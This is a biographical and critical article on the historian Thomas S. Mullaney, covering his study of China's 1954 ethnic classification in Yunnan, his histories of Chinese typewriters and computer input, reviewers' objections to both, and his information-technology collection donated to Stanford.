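# Thomas S. Mullaney, Stanford historian of Chinese technology and computing

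## Who is Thomas Mullaney, and what did his first book show?

Thomas S. Mullaney (born 1978) is an American historian of China who teaches at Stanford University. His first book was about how the Chinese government sorted its citizens into official ethnic groups in the 1950s. Since then he has written mostly about machines, particularly typewriters and computers built or adapted to write Chinese characters. He also directs Stanford's Science, Technology and Society Program and SILICON, an initiative for languages that are endangered or poorly supported on digital devices, according to *Speaker Tom Mullaney*, a page from ATypI, an international association of typographers.

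### Training, posts and prizes

Mullaney grew up in Maryland and earned his first two degrees there, at Johns Hopkins University: a BA in international studies and East Asian studies in 1999 and an MA in humanities in 2000. He completed a doctorate in history at Columbia University in 2006 under Madeleine Zelin, a historian of Chinese business, and his dissertation became his first book. His Stanford faculty profile, *Thomas Mullaney*, lists a place at a 2002 oral history summer institute at Berkeley among his student awards. That training was useful later, since interviews with people who had taken part in the classification work became one of the book's main sources.

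Stanford hired Mullaney as an assistant professor in 2006, gave him tenure as an associate professor in 2012 and made him a full professor of history in 2019. He also holds a courtesy appointment in East Asian Languages and Cultures. He has received the Gores Award, Stanford's highest honour for teaching, according to the Computer History Museum's *Thomas S. Mullaney*.

Only one of Mullaney's major prizes is for his work on ethnicity. In 2011 *Coming to Terms with the Nation* won the book award of the American Historical Association's Pacific Coast Branch. According to the branch's *Pacific Coast Branch Book Award*, the prize goes each year to an outstanding first monograph on any historical subject by a member living in the western United States or one of four Canadian provinces. By then Mullaney had turned to typewriters. In 2013 his article about Chinese typists of the Mao period won the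 Society for the History of Technology's Abbott Payson Usher Prize, which goes to the best scholarly work the society has published in the previous three years.

Mullaney received three awards in 2018. Mellon Foundation's *Stanford University* (2018) lists a New Directions Fellowship worth $300,000 over 33 months, which pays for established scholars to train outside their own field. Stanford News' *Three Stanford scholars awarded Guggenheim Fellowships* (2018) reports the second, a Guggenheim Fellowship, which rewards mid-career scholars, artists and scientists for past work and continuing promise. His Guggenheim project was a history of type design for non-Latin scripts, according to Guggenheim Foundation's *Thomas S. Mullaney*. The third was the John K. Fairbank Prize, given for the best book on East Asian history since 1800. American Historical Association's *John K. Fairbank Prize* lists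 his second monograph, *The Chinese Typewriter*, as the 2018 winner.

The Library of Congress then made him Kluge Chair in Technology and Society, a research residence in Washington by invitation of the Librarian of Congress. Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *Thomas Mullaney Appointed Library of Congress Fellow* announced the chair for 2020–21, starting in spring 2021. The start seems to have been delayed until autumn, because Library of Congress' *Kluge Center Welcomes New Chairs in Residence* (2021) has that year's four chairs beginning in September. University of Minnesota's *Mullaney Awarded 2025 CBI Human-Computer Interaction History Prize* (2025) announced his most recent award, a shared prize in the history of human-computer interaction for his third monograph, *The Chinese Computer*.

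### Four hundred names

*Coming to Terms with the Nation* (University of California Press, published November 2010, copyright 2011) sets out to explain why the People's Republic of China describes itself as a unified country of exactly 56 *minzu*. The word can mean a nationality or an ethnic group, and in official use it means one that the state has recognised. The 56 are the Han majority and 55 minorities. The Ethnic Classification Project (*minzu shibie*) decided which groups would be recognised, and Mullaney's book follows its 1954 expedition to Yunnan, the southwestern border province with the most varied population in the country.

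Specialists already knew that the project had theoretical roots in the Soviet Union, and they had written a good deal about its consequences. But the anthropologist Robert Weller (2011) observed in *Chinese Approaches to Ethnic Diversity* that nobody before Mullaney had shown in detail how the classifiers did the work.

Mullaney begins by asking why the new state wanted a list of ethnic groups at all. The Qing dynasty, which ruled until 1912, wanted tribute and quiet borders from its peoples and had little interest in defining them. The early Republic spoke of only five peoples, and the Nationalist leader Chiang Kai-shek later insisted on a single Chinese *minzu*. The Communists, who were fighting the Nationalists and wanted minority support, promised ethnic groups rights of their own. Once in power, they had to say who held those rights. They also had to keep a very mixed borderland inside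 the country.

Officials first let people give the name of their own group in the census of 1953–54. The registers recorded more than 400 names, over half of them from Yunnan. But the government had also guaranteed every *minzu* at least one seat in the National People's Congress, which was to meet for the first time in the autumn of 1954. Minorities made up about 6% of the population, and with several hundred groups entitled to a seat each, they would have held a far larger share of the seats.

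Under the existing rule, a person who had given the census-taker a name that nobody else used could have claimed a seat in the national legislature. Weller, citing the book, gives 157 names for Yunnan, of which 92 were used by fewer than a hundred people and 20 by exactly one. Vanessa Frangville's review for *China Perspectives* gives more than 200 Yunnan groups; the two reviewers may be drawing on different stages of the count.

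Mullaney treats this as the moment when the Communist state discovered that it did not yet know how to govern people by category. He borrows a phrase from the political scientist James Scott, whose *Seeing Like a State* describes how governments simplify a population to count and administer it. The Party had won the country in 1949, but in Mullaney's account it still had to learn from scholars how to see the population this way.

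### How the team cut the list

The 1954 expedition brought together linguists, ethnologists and Party cadres, who reduced Yunnan's list to roughly 25 groups in about six months. Fourteen of the province's minorities already had an established status, so most of the work was deciding which of the remaining names could be placed in a larger group and which needed their own.

They needed a rule for that, and the book's most surprising finding is that it came from a British army officer, H. R. Davies. He had travelled through Yunnan in the 1890s to explore a possible railway, and had classified the people he met by language alone. In his method, the investigator asks speakers in each place for the same set of common words, writes down their answers and compares the lists. Communities with enough similar words are grouped together, regardless of their customs or what they call themselves.

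The resulting scheme was far shorter than the older Chinese ones, and Chinese ethnologists adopted it under the Republic. Andrea Horbinski (2014), in *Book review*, a set of chapter-by-chapter notes, suggests that part of its appeal was that scholars could use one chart to describe both Yunnan's peoples in the present and how they had branched off from each other in the past. It was also quick and looked scientific. When the Communist government needed experts, it hired these same ethnologists. Davies was later labelled an imperialist spy, but his approach still shaped the official map of a socialist country.

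Officials told the team to merge groups wherever possible, and the scholars did not object, since they had wanted a simpler taxonomy for years. The team was also told that groups had to meet Stalin's definition of a nation, which required a common language, territory, economic life, and psychological make-up expressed in culture. This was harder to follow because Stalin had also tied the nation, in Russian *natsia*, to the capitalist stage of history. Hardly any community in Yunnan had reached that stage by Marxist reckoning, so a strict reader would have found almost no nations there.

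Lin Yaohua, one of the senior ethnologists, found a way around this. He first proposed a broader term, *minzu jituan*, or ethnonational bloc, which covered human groups at any of Stalin's stages. He argued that these groups shared the potential to become a full nationality. He then shortened the term to *minzu* but kept the broader meaning, so a community without capitalism could qualify. In Mullaney's paraphrase, which Horbinski quotes, Lin was defining groups "in terms of what they could become".

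This meant that a researcher could put two communities under one name without showing that they were one people in 1954. It was enough that they could plausibly become one, which depended partly on whether the state would be able to step in and make the merged group real. Mullaney calls the resulting groups "plausible communities". The Yi, today one of Yunnan's largest minorities, are the usual example. Outside observers had long found it faintly ridiculous that the state put such different people under that name while separating others who seemed nearly alike, and they blamed bad ethnography. Weller, who admits to having shared this view, credits Mullaney with showing that the ethnographers knew quite well how different these people were. They expected that using a single category, once the state backed it, would help unite them.

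The team still had to persuade the people themselves, who had given the census other names. Its fieldwork borrowed from the Party's methods, especially the "investigation meeting", a group interview that Mao had developed. Researchers gathered representatives of communities that belonged together on the linguistic evidence and encouraged them to accept a common name. Sometimes the participants needed interpreters to understand one another. The team relied heavily on local notables and minority cadres, whose agreement would carry weight at home and who could also influence the researchers' conclusions.

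Mullaney's chapter on this is titled "The Consent of the Categorized", and the consent was real in that the team asked for it and usually wanted to avoid a quarrel. But it is poor evidence of how people thought of themselves beforehand, because the researchers had little time, arrived with a rough idea of what they hoped to find, and had the backing of the state. Someone who agreed in such a meeting that two groups were branches of one people may have held that view for years or formed it that afternoon.

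### The evidence, and the figure of 56

Mullaney worked from recently declassified reports, census registers and long interviews with surviving members of the expedition. He reproduces much of the raw material in the appendices to *Coming to terms with the nation* (Mullaney, 2011). They include official lists of Yunnan's groups from 1951 and 1953, the names in the 1953–54 census with the population of each, the membership of the research squads, and the size of every group the squads studied in the two phases of the expedition. Readers who doubt his account of the merging can use them to see which groups there were beforehand.

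From this he concludes that the total of 56 was not inevitable. The census had produced hundreds of names, and the older Chinese taxonomies would probably have yielded a list longer than 56. The length of the final list depended on a seat guarantee, a deadline, and scholars who had already decided to classify groups by language. Weller supports the point by noting that the Soviet Union, working from the same Marxist texts, recognised 128 groups in 1989. The argument is more convincing about the exact total than about the larger groups, some of which already had their place before the expedition set out. A different team might well have returned with 20 names or 40, but either list would very likely have included the Yi.

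The book's last chapter follows the group names that did not become official *minzu*. Some survive in reference works as synonyms or branches of an official *minzu*. Others belong to people whom the state still counts as "yet to be classified", and "newly discovered" groups occasionally appear. Because *minzu* has become an official term, some Chinese ethnologists now use *zuqun*, a word from Taiwan, to discuss ethnic groups outside the state's list. Meanwhile, people have grown up as members of the official *minzu*. Mullaney reasonably concludes that the accuracy of the 1954 classification "has changed over time". A grouping that was doubtful when the team proposed it can fit people's sense of themselves rather well two generations later.

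### Objections

Benedict Anderson, the theorist of nationalism, wrote the book's foreword. The philosopher of science Ian Hacking called the book "the most brilliant study yet" of how nationality comes into being, though his remark appears among the publisher's endorsements, which are chosen for their praise.

Weller praised the book warmly but wanted to know more about the Party's side of the project. Mullaney holds that the categories came more from ethnologists and linguists than from Party officials, and he keeps "ethnic" in his translation of the project's name partly for that reason. But the people he interviewed were ethnographers from the expedition, who are likely to remember their own part best. The declassified reports partly offset this, but they are largely the expedition's own paperwork, and what the leadership in Beijing wanted from the expedition remains less well known.

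Weller also questioned the contrast with the Soviet Union, where Stalin's definition of the *natsia* had not settled the categories either. Soviet ethnographers argued at length over classification and used a looser term, *natsional'nost'*, for a community conscious of itself as a nationality. If that is right, Lin Yaohua's wider reading of *minzu* departed from Stalin's text but brought China closer to Soviet practice. Davies may have supplied the linguistic chart, but the Soviet example could still have shown Chinese officials how loosely they could apply the theory.

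Doctrine may also have constrained the team less than Mullaney suggests. He writes at length about the effort to reconcile the Yunnan classification with Stalin's criteria, and he treats Lin's solution as removing a real obstacle. But the researchers had to shorten a list before a congress met, and people easily adapt political language under that sort of pressure. Lin may have been justifying something the team would have done anyway. A historian could settle the question by finding a community that was classified differently because of Stalin's criteria, against both the linguistic evidence and local politics. None of the book's reviewers mentions such a case.

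*Central State, Local Governments, Ethnic Groups and the Minzu Identification in Yunnan* (2009) gives some support to this doubt. The article appeared in *Modern Asian Studies* before the book and cites an earlier paper of Mullaney's. It too finds that Soviet ideas had little influence on the results. But whereas Mullaney attributes the results to a team with a method, the article attributes them to local governments, ethnic elites, ordinary villagers and chance, and argues that decisions followed no consistent standard from case to case. It also stresses how much the project had in common with imperial frontier management, whereas Mullaney's ethnologists rejected the old imperial taxonomies and thought they were doing something new.

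Mullaney and the article disagree partly because they cover different periods. Mullaney studies a single expedition in 1954, when one group of similarly trained scholars made most of the decisions, and the article acknowledges in its notes that language was the key criterion for Western-trained researchers such as Lin. The article covers the 1950s to the 1980s, which gives local interests far more time to have an effect. Both can be right about imperial continuity, since scholars may disown their predecessors while the officials around them keep old habits. But if local bargaining shaped many of the outcomes in 1954, the scheme inherited from Davies explains less of the final list than Mullaney's account implies. In his chapter on the meetings, local notables mostly help the team win agreement, while the article gives them and the local governments a larger part in the decisions.

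The list was still unfinished in the early 1980s. Fei Xiaotong, one of China's best-known anthropologists, explained in 1980 why identification was incomplete, and in 1982 about 800,000 people remained unclassified. Weller wondered how categories that the ethnographers had treated as potential became 56 fixed peoples, each with its own history. Horbinski, who thought Mullaney substantially right, complained that a third of the book seemed to be missing. Mullaney planned to go further with a project called *Ethnic Potential*, described in his Stanford profile, about what followed the merging of nearly 400 communities into 55. Officials, scholars and minority elites had to choose a standard dialect, costume, dance and history for each new group, and every choice turned some other community's version into a variant. The project is not among the books he has published since.

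## How did Mullaney explain the typing of Chinese, from typewriters to computers?

Mullaney came to typewriters through an interest in how things disappear. Soon after arriving at Stanford, he organised a lecture series, Project Absentia, and asked scholars what disappearance meant in their own fields. One linguist spoke about the death of languages. Mullaney had to give the closing talk, in about 2007, and chose to discuss Chinese characters whose sound and meaning nobody remembers. He wondered whether emperors had banned them, but people had mostly just stopped using them, he recalled in a Sixth Tone interview, *Decoding the Chinese Computer* (2025).

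He suspected that mass production had played a part. A set of printing type usually includes only one form of a character. Once printers can print that form in huge numbers, the other forms become rare without anyone destroying them. Mullaney considered which machines might have had this effect, beginning with movable type. When he got to typewriters, he realised he did not know whether a Chinese one had ever existed. The best earlier work he could find was an undergraduate thesis.

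A Western typewriter has a key for every letter, but Chinese has tens of thousands of characters, and even routine office work requires a couple of thousand. *The Chinese Typewriter* (Mullaney, 2017) begins with the imaginary machines that this mismatch inspired in the Western press, including one with a twelve-foot keyboard and 5,000 keys.

He argues that the mismatch is fairly recent. Printers in imperial China had no such problem, because a woodblock carver could cut any character a calligrapher had drawn. In *Typing Chinese*, a 2025 Made in China Journal podcast, he dates the change to the electric telegraph. A telegraph operator can send only the symbols a code already contains, and a Chinese code needs thousands of them. Some Chinese reformers concluded that the country would have to give up characters to become modern, while others set out to build machines that could handle them.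 *The Left-Handed Kid*, Fisher's review for the *London Review of Books*, calls the book "secretly a history of translation and empire", presumably referring to this larger story.

### A tray instead of a keyboard

The first Chinese typewriters used in offices had no keys. Devello Sheffield, an American missionary, had built a prototype in the late nineteenth century with 4,662 characters arranged in rings on a wheel, but nobody manufactured it. The Commercial Press, a Shanghai publisher, later mass-produced a machine by the engineer Shu Zhendong. The standard tray-bed typewriter has a flat tray of 2,450 loose metal characters in a grid of 35 by 70.

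The typist slides the tray with the left hand, moves a mechanical arm over the right character with the right hand, and presses a lever. The machine lifts the piece of metal, strikes it against the paper and drops it back into its place. In an essay on typing under Mao, Mullaney explains that typists learned roughly where each character was and then looked for it, rather than memorising 2,450 positions. Courses lasted one to three months and included drills on common pairs, such as the two characters of the word for "student".

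Mao's political campaigns gave these typists an enormous amount of work. Offices needed new study materials practically every week, often in 10 to 100 copies, which was too few for a printing press and too many to write out by hand. The tray came from the factory in dictionary order, so the characters of "Mao Zedong" were far apart. But the characters were loose, and typists began to put *mao*, *ze* and *dong* side by side, with *zhu* and *xi* close by, because *Mao zhuxi* means "Chairman Mao". They called the new arrangement *lianxiang*, which Mullaney translates as "connected thought".

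Mullaney writes that the best typists tripled their speed this way, from about 20 characters a minute to about 60. Shen Yunfen, a young army typist and the only one he names, improved less, from around 2,000 characters an hour to nearly 3,400, or from 33 a minute to 57. Her figures appeared in the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, which was celebrating her as a model worker, so they are not a neutral test. Still, the method plausibly helped. Caixin Global's *How Chinese Typewriters Led Way to Predictive Text on Smartphones* (2016) notes that campaign language kept repeating the same phrases, and a typist who knew the phrases knew which characters to group.

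In "The Moveable Typewriter", his 2012 article on these typists, Mullaney called their layouts an early form of predictive text. The comparison works if predictive text means any arrangement that puts the likely next character within easy reach. A phone goes further by changing its suggestions after every word, while the tray reflects predictions the typist made beforehand and stays the same until the typist rearranges it.

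### Two corners and a window

Lin Yutang, a Chinese writer whose books sold very well in the United States, wanted a Chinese typewriter with a keyboard. He had spent years working on how to look up characters in dictionaries and filing systems, and he eventually realized that a good lookup system could also be used in a typewriter. In 1947 he presented the MingKwai ("clear and quick"), which had 72 keys and was only slightly larger than an ordinary typewriter.

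In Lin's system, the typist presses one key for the shape at a character's top left corner and another for the shape at its bottom right. These keystrokes shift the type inside the machine without printing anything, and up to eight characters with those two corners come into view in a small window, which Lin called the "Magic Eye". The typist picks one by pressing a number key, and the machine prints it.

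According to *The Uncanny Keyboard*, an excerpt from Mullaney's typewriter book, the 72 keys consist of 36 for the first step, 28 for the second and eight number keys. That allows 36 × 28 = 1,008 pairs of corners. With eight candidates for each pair, three keystrokes can reach 1,008 × 8 = 8,064 positions. Lin filled most of these positions with about 7,000 full characters and half-width pieces, according to Sixth Tone's *The MingKwai Experiment* (2026), an article by one of the researchers who reconstructed his layout. Lin advertised more than 90,000 characters because a typist could also combine the half-width pieces. The researchers found that only about 31,000 of these combinations were characters in use.

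The MingKwai never went on sale, and its only known prototype was missing for decades. Mullaney nevertheless treats it as the beginning of modern Chinese typing, because it turned writing into a kind of search. "This is like Eve," he said in *How this long-lost Chinese typewriter from the 1940s changed modern computing* (Feng, 2025).

Language Log's *The many myths about the Chinese typewriter* (2025), by contrast, credits Lin with little more than a better way of analysing strokes, and points out that most people now enter characters by their pronunciation. That is a fair objection to Lin's two-corner method, but less so to his window, since users still type, look at a list and choose. A Taiwanese company also licensed the two-corner method in the 1980s to develop Chinese computers, which is some evidence of direct influence. But Mullaney's phrase "the beginning of it all" is too strong,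 because telegraph clerks had been turning numbers into characters since the nineteenth century, and a rival inventor was building an electric typewriter on that principle in the same years as Lin.

### What happens when someone types "ma"

In *The Race to Type in Chinese*, a review of both of Mullaney's books on the subject, Chatwin (2025) observes that computers brought the problem back in a harder form. Early machines had little memory, and a set of Chinese characters took up perhaps a hundred times as much of it as the Latin alphabet. The machines also used the American QWERTY keyboard.

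To write 马 ("horse", pronounced *ma*) today, a user types M and A. A program called an input method intercepts the letters before they reach the document, searches its memory for characters with that sound, and displays them in a numbered list. The list will probably also include 妈 ("mother") and 吗 (a word that marks a question). The user presses the number beside 马, and the character appears in the text. Mullaney sums this up in *Chinese typewriter anticipated predictive text, finds historian* (2012) by saying that in Beijing "Q doesn't mean Q".

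This method relies on pinyin, the official spelling of Mandarin in Latin letters. Users can usually leave out most of the spelling of longer phrases. Mullaney's example is *zhrmghg*, the first letters of the seven syllables in the Chinese name of the People's Republic of China. The full spelling has 23 letters. Other input methods ignore sound. In Wubi, which was popular in the 1980s and 1990s, the keys stand for parts of a character's shape. Wubi is faster for experts but takes much longer to learn.

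### Writing by retrieval

Mullaney calls this way of typing *hypography*. The keys pressed are instructions for finding a symbol, which the machine retrieves from a store filled in advance, whereas in ordinary typing each key is the symbol itself. *The Chinese Computer* (2024) follows the practice from the 1940s to the present. Mullaney thinks hypography marks a new era in the history of writing, now about fifty years old, and he denies that it was solely a Chinese achievement.

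Mullaney's best example is Samuel Caldwell, an engineering professor at MIT who could neither speak nor read Chinese. Caldwell and his wife used to have Chinese students to dinner, and one of them remarked that Chinese has no letters but its characters do have a "spelling". The student meant stroke order, the fixed sequence in which people learn to write the lines of each character. Caldwell saw that a logical circuit could work with such a sequence.

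With his machine, the Sinotype of 1959, the operator entered a character's strokes in order, and the circuit used them to find the finished character in memory rather than drawing it stroke by stroke. Stanford University's *80,000-plus characters, one keyboard* describes the keystrokes as having become the character's address.

Chan-hui Yeh, a Taiwan-born engineer, was a student at the Virginia Military Institute in 1958 when he heard the historian Arnold Toynbee predict that China's language problem would bring about its collapse. On this view, an alphabet would break the bond between people who spoke differently but read the same characters. The idea bothered Yeh for years, and he left IBM, where he worked on quality control, to work on the language problem. In the 1970s his company released the IPX, a computer system for typesetting and transmitting Chinese, which Taiwan's newspapers and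 tax registry adopted.

Yeh told Mullaney that an architect of China's script reform once saw the IPX and said that if it had existed ten or twenty years earlier, nobody would have needed to simplify the characters. Mullaney cannot confirm the story but likes the reasoning. The simplified characters introduced in the 1950s have fewer strokes, which helps people who write by hand, but a machine that retrieves whole characters can retrieve a complicated one as easily as a simple one.

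Mullaney put Lois Lew on the cover of the book, although she was a typist and not an inventor. In the 1940s the engineer Chung-chin Kao designed an electric Chinese typewriter, which IBM developed into a prototype. The operator typed each of some 5,400 characters by entering its four-digit code. To show that a person could do this at speed, Kao hired Lew, who had left school after the middle grades and was working in an IBM factory. She typed from memory on stages in the United States and China, in front of hundreds of journalists and officials. In *Meet the mystery woman who mastered IBM’s Chinese typewriter*, Mullaney (2021) describes repeatedly noticing the same smiling woman in old pictures before he learned who she was. When they spoke on the phone, about seventy years after the demonstrations, she recited a few codes. He checked three against the manual, and all were right.

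Mullaney gives operators this much space because the companies' doubts were largely about them. Engineers understood how such machines worked but did not believe that an ordinary typist could learn to use one, and only a typist could prove them wrong. Mullaney is also wary of histories that simply add a few brilliant women to the list of brilliant men. In the records of Chinese typing schools, he found that 30 to 40% of the students were men. The public has forgotten these men because the West had a stock figure of the "typewriter girl" and no male equivalent.

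Lew's performances proved that the codes could be learned, but showed less about how much effort that took. The linguist J. Marshall Unger discusses this in *Handling Chinese Characters on Computers* (Unger, 2024), a severe review of the book. Kao's own side estimated in 1944 that an operator would need two months to memorise 1,000 codes and another month to use them well. In the 1970s and 1980s, the Japanese researcher Yamada Hisao and his colleagues tested this properly. They found that arbitrary codes of two or three keys, with no memory aids, gave the fastest typing, but that learning 2,304 characters this way took around 1,000 hours. Yamada's work supports Kao and Lew rather well, and Unger reasonably complains that Mullaney leaves it out.

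### Is there anything wrong with characters?

In May 2016, while still working on these books, Mullaney publicly disagreed with the science fiction writer Ted Chiang about the Chinese script. Chiang had imagined in the *New Yorker* a China with a phonetic script, and had called characters a millstone around the neck of Chinese culture. Mullaney replied in *Foreign Policy*, in an article that ChinaFile carries as *Chinese Is Not a Backward Language* (2016). He wrote that Europeans from Hegel onwards had ranked Chinese below alphabetic languages on a scale of human progress. Scholars had since abandoned that scale, he argued, but critics now reached the same verdict by calling the script inefficient, which he called "Orientalism 2.0". He pointed out that China had a literacy rate above 95%, a huge internet industry and fast ways of typing.

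David Moser, a scholar of Chinese in Beijing, replied to Mullaney within days in *Backward Thinking about Orientalism and Chinese Characters*. His first complaint is that Mullaney confuses the language with the script. He says that no serious linguist calls the Chinese language backward, but many think its script is hard to learn. The harshest critics of characters were Chinese, including the writer Lu Xun and, in 1936, Mao. Programmers needed more than two decades to make typing characters about as easy as typing letters, which Moser thinks shows how real the problem was. He adds that nobody would cite spell-checkers as proof that English spelling is sensible. Input methods also don't help children, who spend years learning to write characters by hand, or adults who forget how to.

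Critics said for a century that China could not have modern information technology without an alphabet, and Mullaney is clearly right that they were wrong. He also shows that ridicule of the script has a long and often racist history. But that history does not explain why any particular person today finds characters inefficient. Language Log's *Firestorm over Chinese characters* pointed out that Chiang's piece was a thought experiment for a series on things that might be "uninvented".

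Moser shows that the Chinese script causes difficulties that typing does not remove, and that a person can say so without prejudice. He is less convincing about how large those difficulties are. His reply gives no figures for the extra hours Chinese children spend learning the script, and a high literacy rate suggests that most of them do learn it.

### How much does computing owe to China?

Nearly ten years later Moser reviewed *The Chinese Computer*, and by then his views were closer to Mullaney's. He calls the book fascinating and says that for him the problem of input "has effectively been solved". He also accepts Mullaney's view that people who can no longer write some characters by hand are not illiterate, because writing itself has changed.

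Moser objects mainly to a sentence near the end of the book: "It was China and the non-Western world that saved the Western-designed computer." He finds this exaggerated and at odds with the international collaboration that the rest of the book describes. His objection has merit, since Caldwell worked at MIT and Yeh in California, and Mullaney himself says that his story is not one of Chinese engineers struggling against the West.

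Unger attacks the same passage in more detail. In it, Mullaney lists techniques and says that without them Western computers would have had little presence outside Europe and the Americas. Unger replies that several of them, such as the software that joins Arabic letters, concern display and have little to do with input. Others met needs that Japan had as well. He sees no evidence that any of them owes its existence to Chinese input methods. Mullaney's claim is stronger if it is only about use, because a computer that could not handle Chinese, Arabic or Hindi would have been of little help to most of the world, whoever wrote the software.

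Both reviewers also think Mullaney overstates the importance of speed. Early in the book, he describes a 2013 typing contest in which, by his account, Huang Zhenyu used Wubi to copy a speech at 221.9 characters a minute. Mullaney equates this with more than 200 English words a minute. But according to Unger, the average Chinese word takes about 1.7 characters, which reduces Huang's speed to about 130 words a minute. Jonathan Smith, commenting under Moser's review, cites a Chinese report that names a different winner. Most people who type are also composing, not copying a text as Huang was. They overwhelmingly choose pinyin, which Mullaney concedes is slower than the best shape-based methods.

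The link between Mao-era typists and today's phones needs similar care. In 2012 Mullaney said that the typists had *anticipated* predictive text. He has since gone further, writing that their techniques became the basis of Chinese computing systems as early as the 1970s. In his introduction to ChinaFile's *China's Typing Triumph* (2024), an excerpt from the book, he says that today's predictive text "owes its direct lineage" to Chinese input methods.

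Moser accepts the Chinese origin of predictive text, but he credits linguists of the 1950s rather than typists. Unger doubts the whole list of techniques, including predictive text. Mullaney's most concrete link between the typists and computers is the word *lianxiang*, which the typists used for their trays and which is also the Chinese name of the computer maker Lenovo. But *lianxiang* is an ordinary Chinese word for the association of ideas, and an engineer could have chosen it without having seen a typist's tray.

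Contingent Magazine's *Pieces That A Machine Can Comprehend* (2024) reports that Caldwell's Sinotype already had features for "predicting" Chinese text, and that Caldwell had started from his students' remarks about stroke order. Typists and engineers seem to have reached a similar idea separately, because anyone who has to find one character among thousands will want the likely ones close at hand. Mullaney partly allows for this when he writes that later engineers borrowed from the typewriter "whether consciously or not". It is well documented that the typists had the idea first, but the engineers' version descends directly from theirs only if the engineers knew of the typists' trays and copied them.

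In *Codes of Modernity* (2023), the historian Uluğ Kuzuoğlu doubts that a "celebratory history" of fitting characters to Western machines can explain modern Chinese writing, because reformers also fought over alphabets, literacy and whose speech the script should represent. Unger quotes this broader criticism and reads it as aimed partly at Mullaney. Pinyin input, for example, works best for people who speak standard Mandarin. Those who grew up with Cantonese or another Chinese language have to learn Mandarin pronunciation before they can type with it, which Lin's two-corner method did not require.

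## How did he build his collection, and why is it at Stanford?

No single archive held the sources that Mullaney needed for his books on typing. In a 2021 essay for the *South China Morning Post*, he wrote that a historian of American computing could spend a whole career in the Computer History Museum in California, but he found nothing comparable for China. He worked through more than 50 collections in mainland China, Taiwan, Japan, the United States and seven European countries. These still left large gaps, so he began to buy things himself.

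### Junk shops, churches and a suitcase

For about eight years he searched secondhand bookshops, junk shops and online auctions for anything to do with Chinese telegraphy, typing, printing or computing. He treated each find as a source, reading it, scanning the pictures he might need, citing it in a footnote and putting it on a shelf. When the shelves were full, he used the floor and then the garage.

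Machines were harder to find, even in China. In the summer of 2009 Mullaney went from stall to stall at Panjiayuan, Beijing's best-known antiques market, asking for Chinese typewriters. One man in his sixties answered *meiyou*, which usually means "I don't have one", but Mullaney understood him to mean that no such thing existed.

Few people in China ever saw a Chinese typewriter, which makes it less surprising that the collection is at Stanford. Jackson Lu, who runs a private typewriter museum in Shanghai, says in the Los Angeles Times article *Before the computer, there was something almost as complex* that under Communist rule only institutions could own the machines and had to register them with the police. He says many were lost in the Cultural Revolution. A retired clerk told the newspaper that her state company kept its typewriter in a locked office in the 1980s, and that she never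 got a proper look at it.

Many of Mullaney's machines were gifts. A Chinese Christian church in San Francisco gave him his first, a Double Pigeon made in Shanghai in the Mao period, which the church had used to produce its weekly bulletin. In HK Magazine's *Chinese Typewriters Exist, and Tom Mullaney Wants to Save Them*, he said it was still his favourite. After he began blogging about his research, strangers and librarians offered him more machines, often because they would otherwise have been thrown away. Greenwood's *A professor's hunt for the rarest Chinese typewriter*, a 2025 *New York Times* article, describes him flying home from London in 2010 with a 50-pound typewriter in a suitcase. He also cold-called private collectors and used a genealogy site to look for the heirs of a machine's last known owner.

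By 2016 he had 12 machines. He has since called his collection the world's largest on modern Chinese information technology. That may well be right, though nobody seems to have compared collections systematically. He was more cautious about the typewriters alone, saying in BuzzFeed News' *How This Decades-Old Technology Ushered In Predictive Text* that the national libraries of China and Japan might have more.

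### What is in it

The Thomas S. Mullaney East Asian Information Technology History Collection covers about 1900 to the present. It includes typewriters, word processors, computers, telegraph code books, typing manuals, fonts, operating systems and other software. Mullaney also collected more ordinary items, such as self-published Chinese magazines and papers on how the country redesigned its government stationery and adopted Western punctuation marks in the 1910s. Historians can learn from such documents how offices used the machines, which they could not learn from the machines alone.

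Jordan (2021), in *Stanford Libraries receives a remarkable East Asian information technology collection*, mentions that the collection includes Chinese-language manuals for personal computers made by Cromemco, a company that two Stanford students founded and named after their dormitory, Crothers Memorial Hall. The collection is strongest on China, and the library planned to buy more Japanese material and start a Korean section.

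Stanford puts the collection at more than 2,000 items, while Mullaney gives a figure of more than 2,500 in an essay from the same year. Neither explains the count. Cataloguers had not finished their work, so both figures are probably estimates.

### Showing it to the public

In January 2016 Mullaney opened a first exhibition, *The Chinese Typewriter: The Design and Science of East Asian Information Technology*, in Stanford's East Asia Library, where it ran until September. It showed three of his machines alongside items from the library's collection. He called it a "proto-exhibit" and wanted a larger version to tour the world for five years, visiting small community museums as well as big ones. His online appeal, "Save the Chinese Typewriter", raised about $13,500. He hoped to take the exhibition to Hong Kong and Beijing, among other places, according to The Beijinger's *Help Bring the First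 Chinese Typewriter Exhibition around the World*.

The larger version, "Radical Machines: Chinese in the Information Age", opened at the San Diego Chinese Historical Museum on 21 January 2017, according to USC US-China Institute's *Radical Machines*. It then went to the museum at San Francisco's airport and, from October 2018 to March 2019, to the Museum of Chinese in America (MOCA) in New York. MOCA's *Radical Machines* lists propaganda posters, photographs and code books alongside the typewriters and computers. The New York museum added pieces of its own, including the oldest known Chinese typewriter in the Western Hemisphere. Jordan's account of the tour names only these three American cities, so the exhibition seems never to have reached the countries whose history it covered.

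### "Return them to their home countries!"

In 2021 Mullaney gave the collection to Stanford Libraries, along with a detailed bibliography and high-resolution scans. When he mentioned the gift in a TikTok video, an anonymous commenter told him to return the items to their home countries. Mullaney usually ignored such comments, but he thought this one was fair. He asked himself whether he was "the tomb raider of Chinese computing history" and wrote his *South China Morning Post* essay in reply.

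Mullaney says he first tried to find the collection a home in China. He asked colleagues about a Chinese museum of computing that could look after it and give researchers access, but learned of none. Museums of calligraphy and book history told him that they only collected art and that he should try a science museum. American and European museums also turned him down. He told Jordan that many libraries did not want the machines and that museums did not want the paper.

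A fire or a burst pipe could have destroyed everything in his garage. Only three examples of the first mass-produced Chinese typewriter were known, and one of them had narrowly survived a fire at the New York museum. Mullaney had a second child on the way and no room left at home, so he wrote to Stanford's head librarian, who replied within half an hour that the library would take both the machines and the paper.

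Mullaney also points out that the technology never belonged to one country, since engineers in many places built it. This is a good argument against calling a move to China a "return". There is no obvious reason, for example, to send Shanghai a typewriter that a San Francisco church used for its bulletin. The argument is weaker for things he bought from sellers in China, and he does not say how much of the collection came from there.

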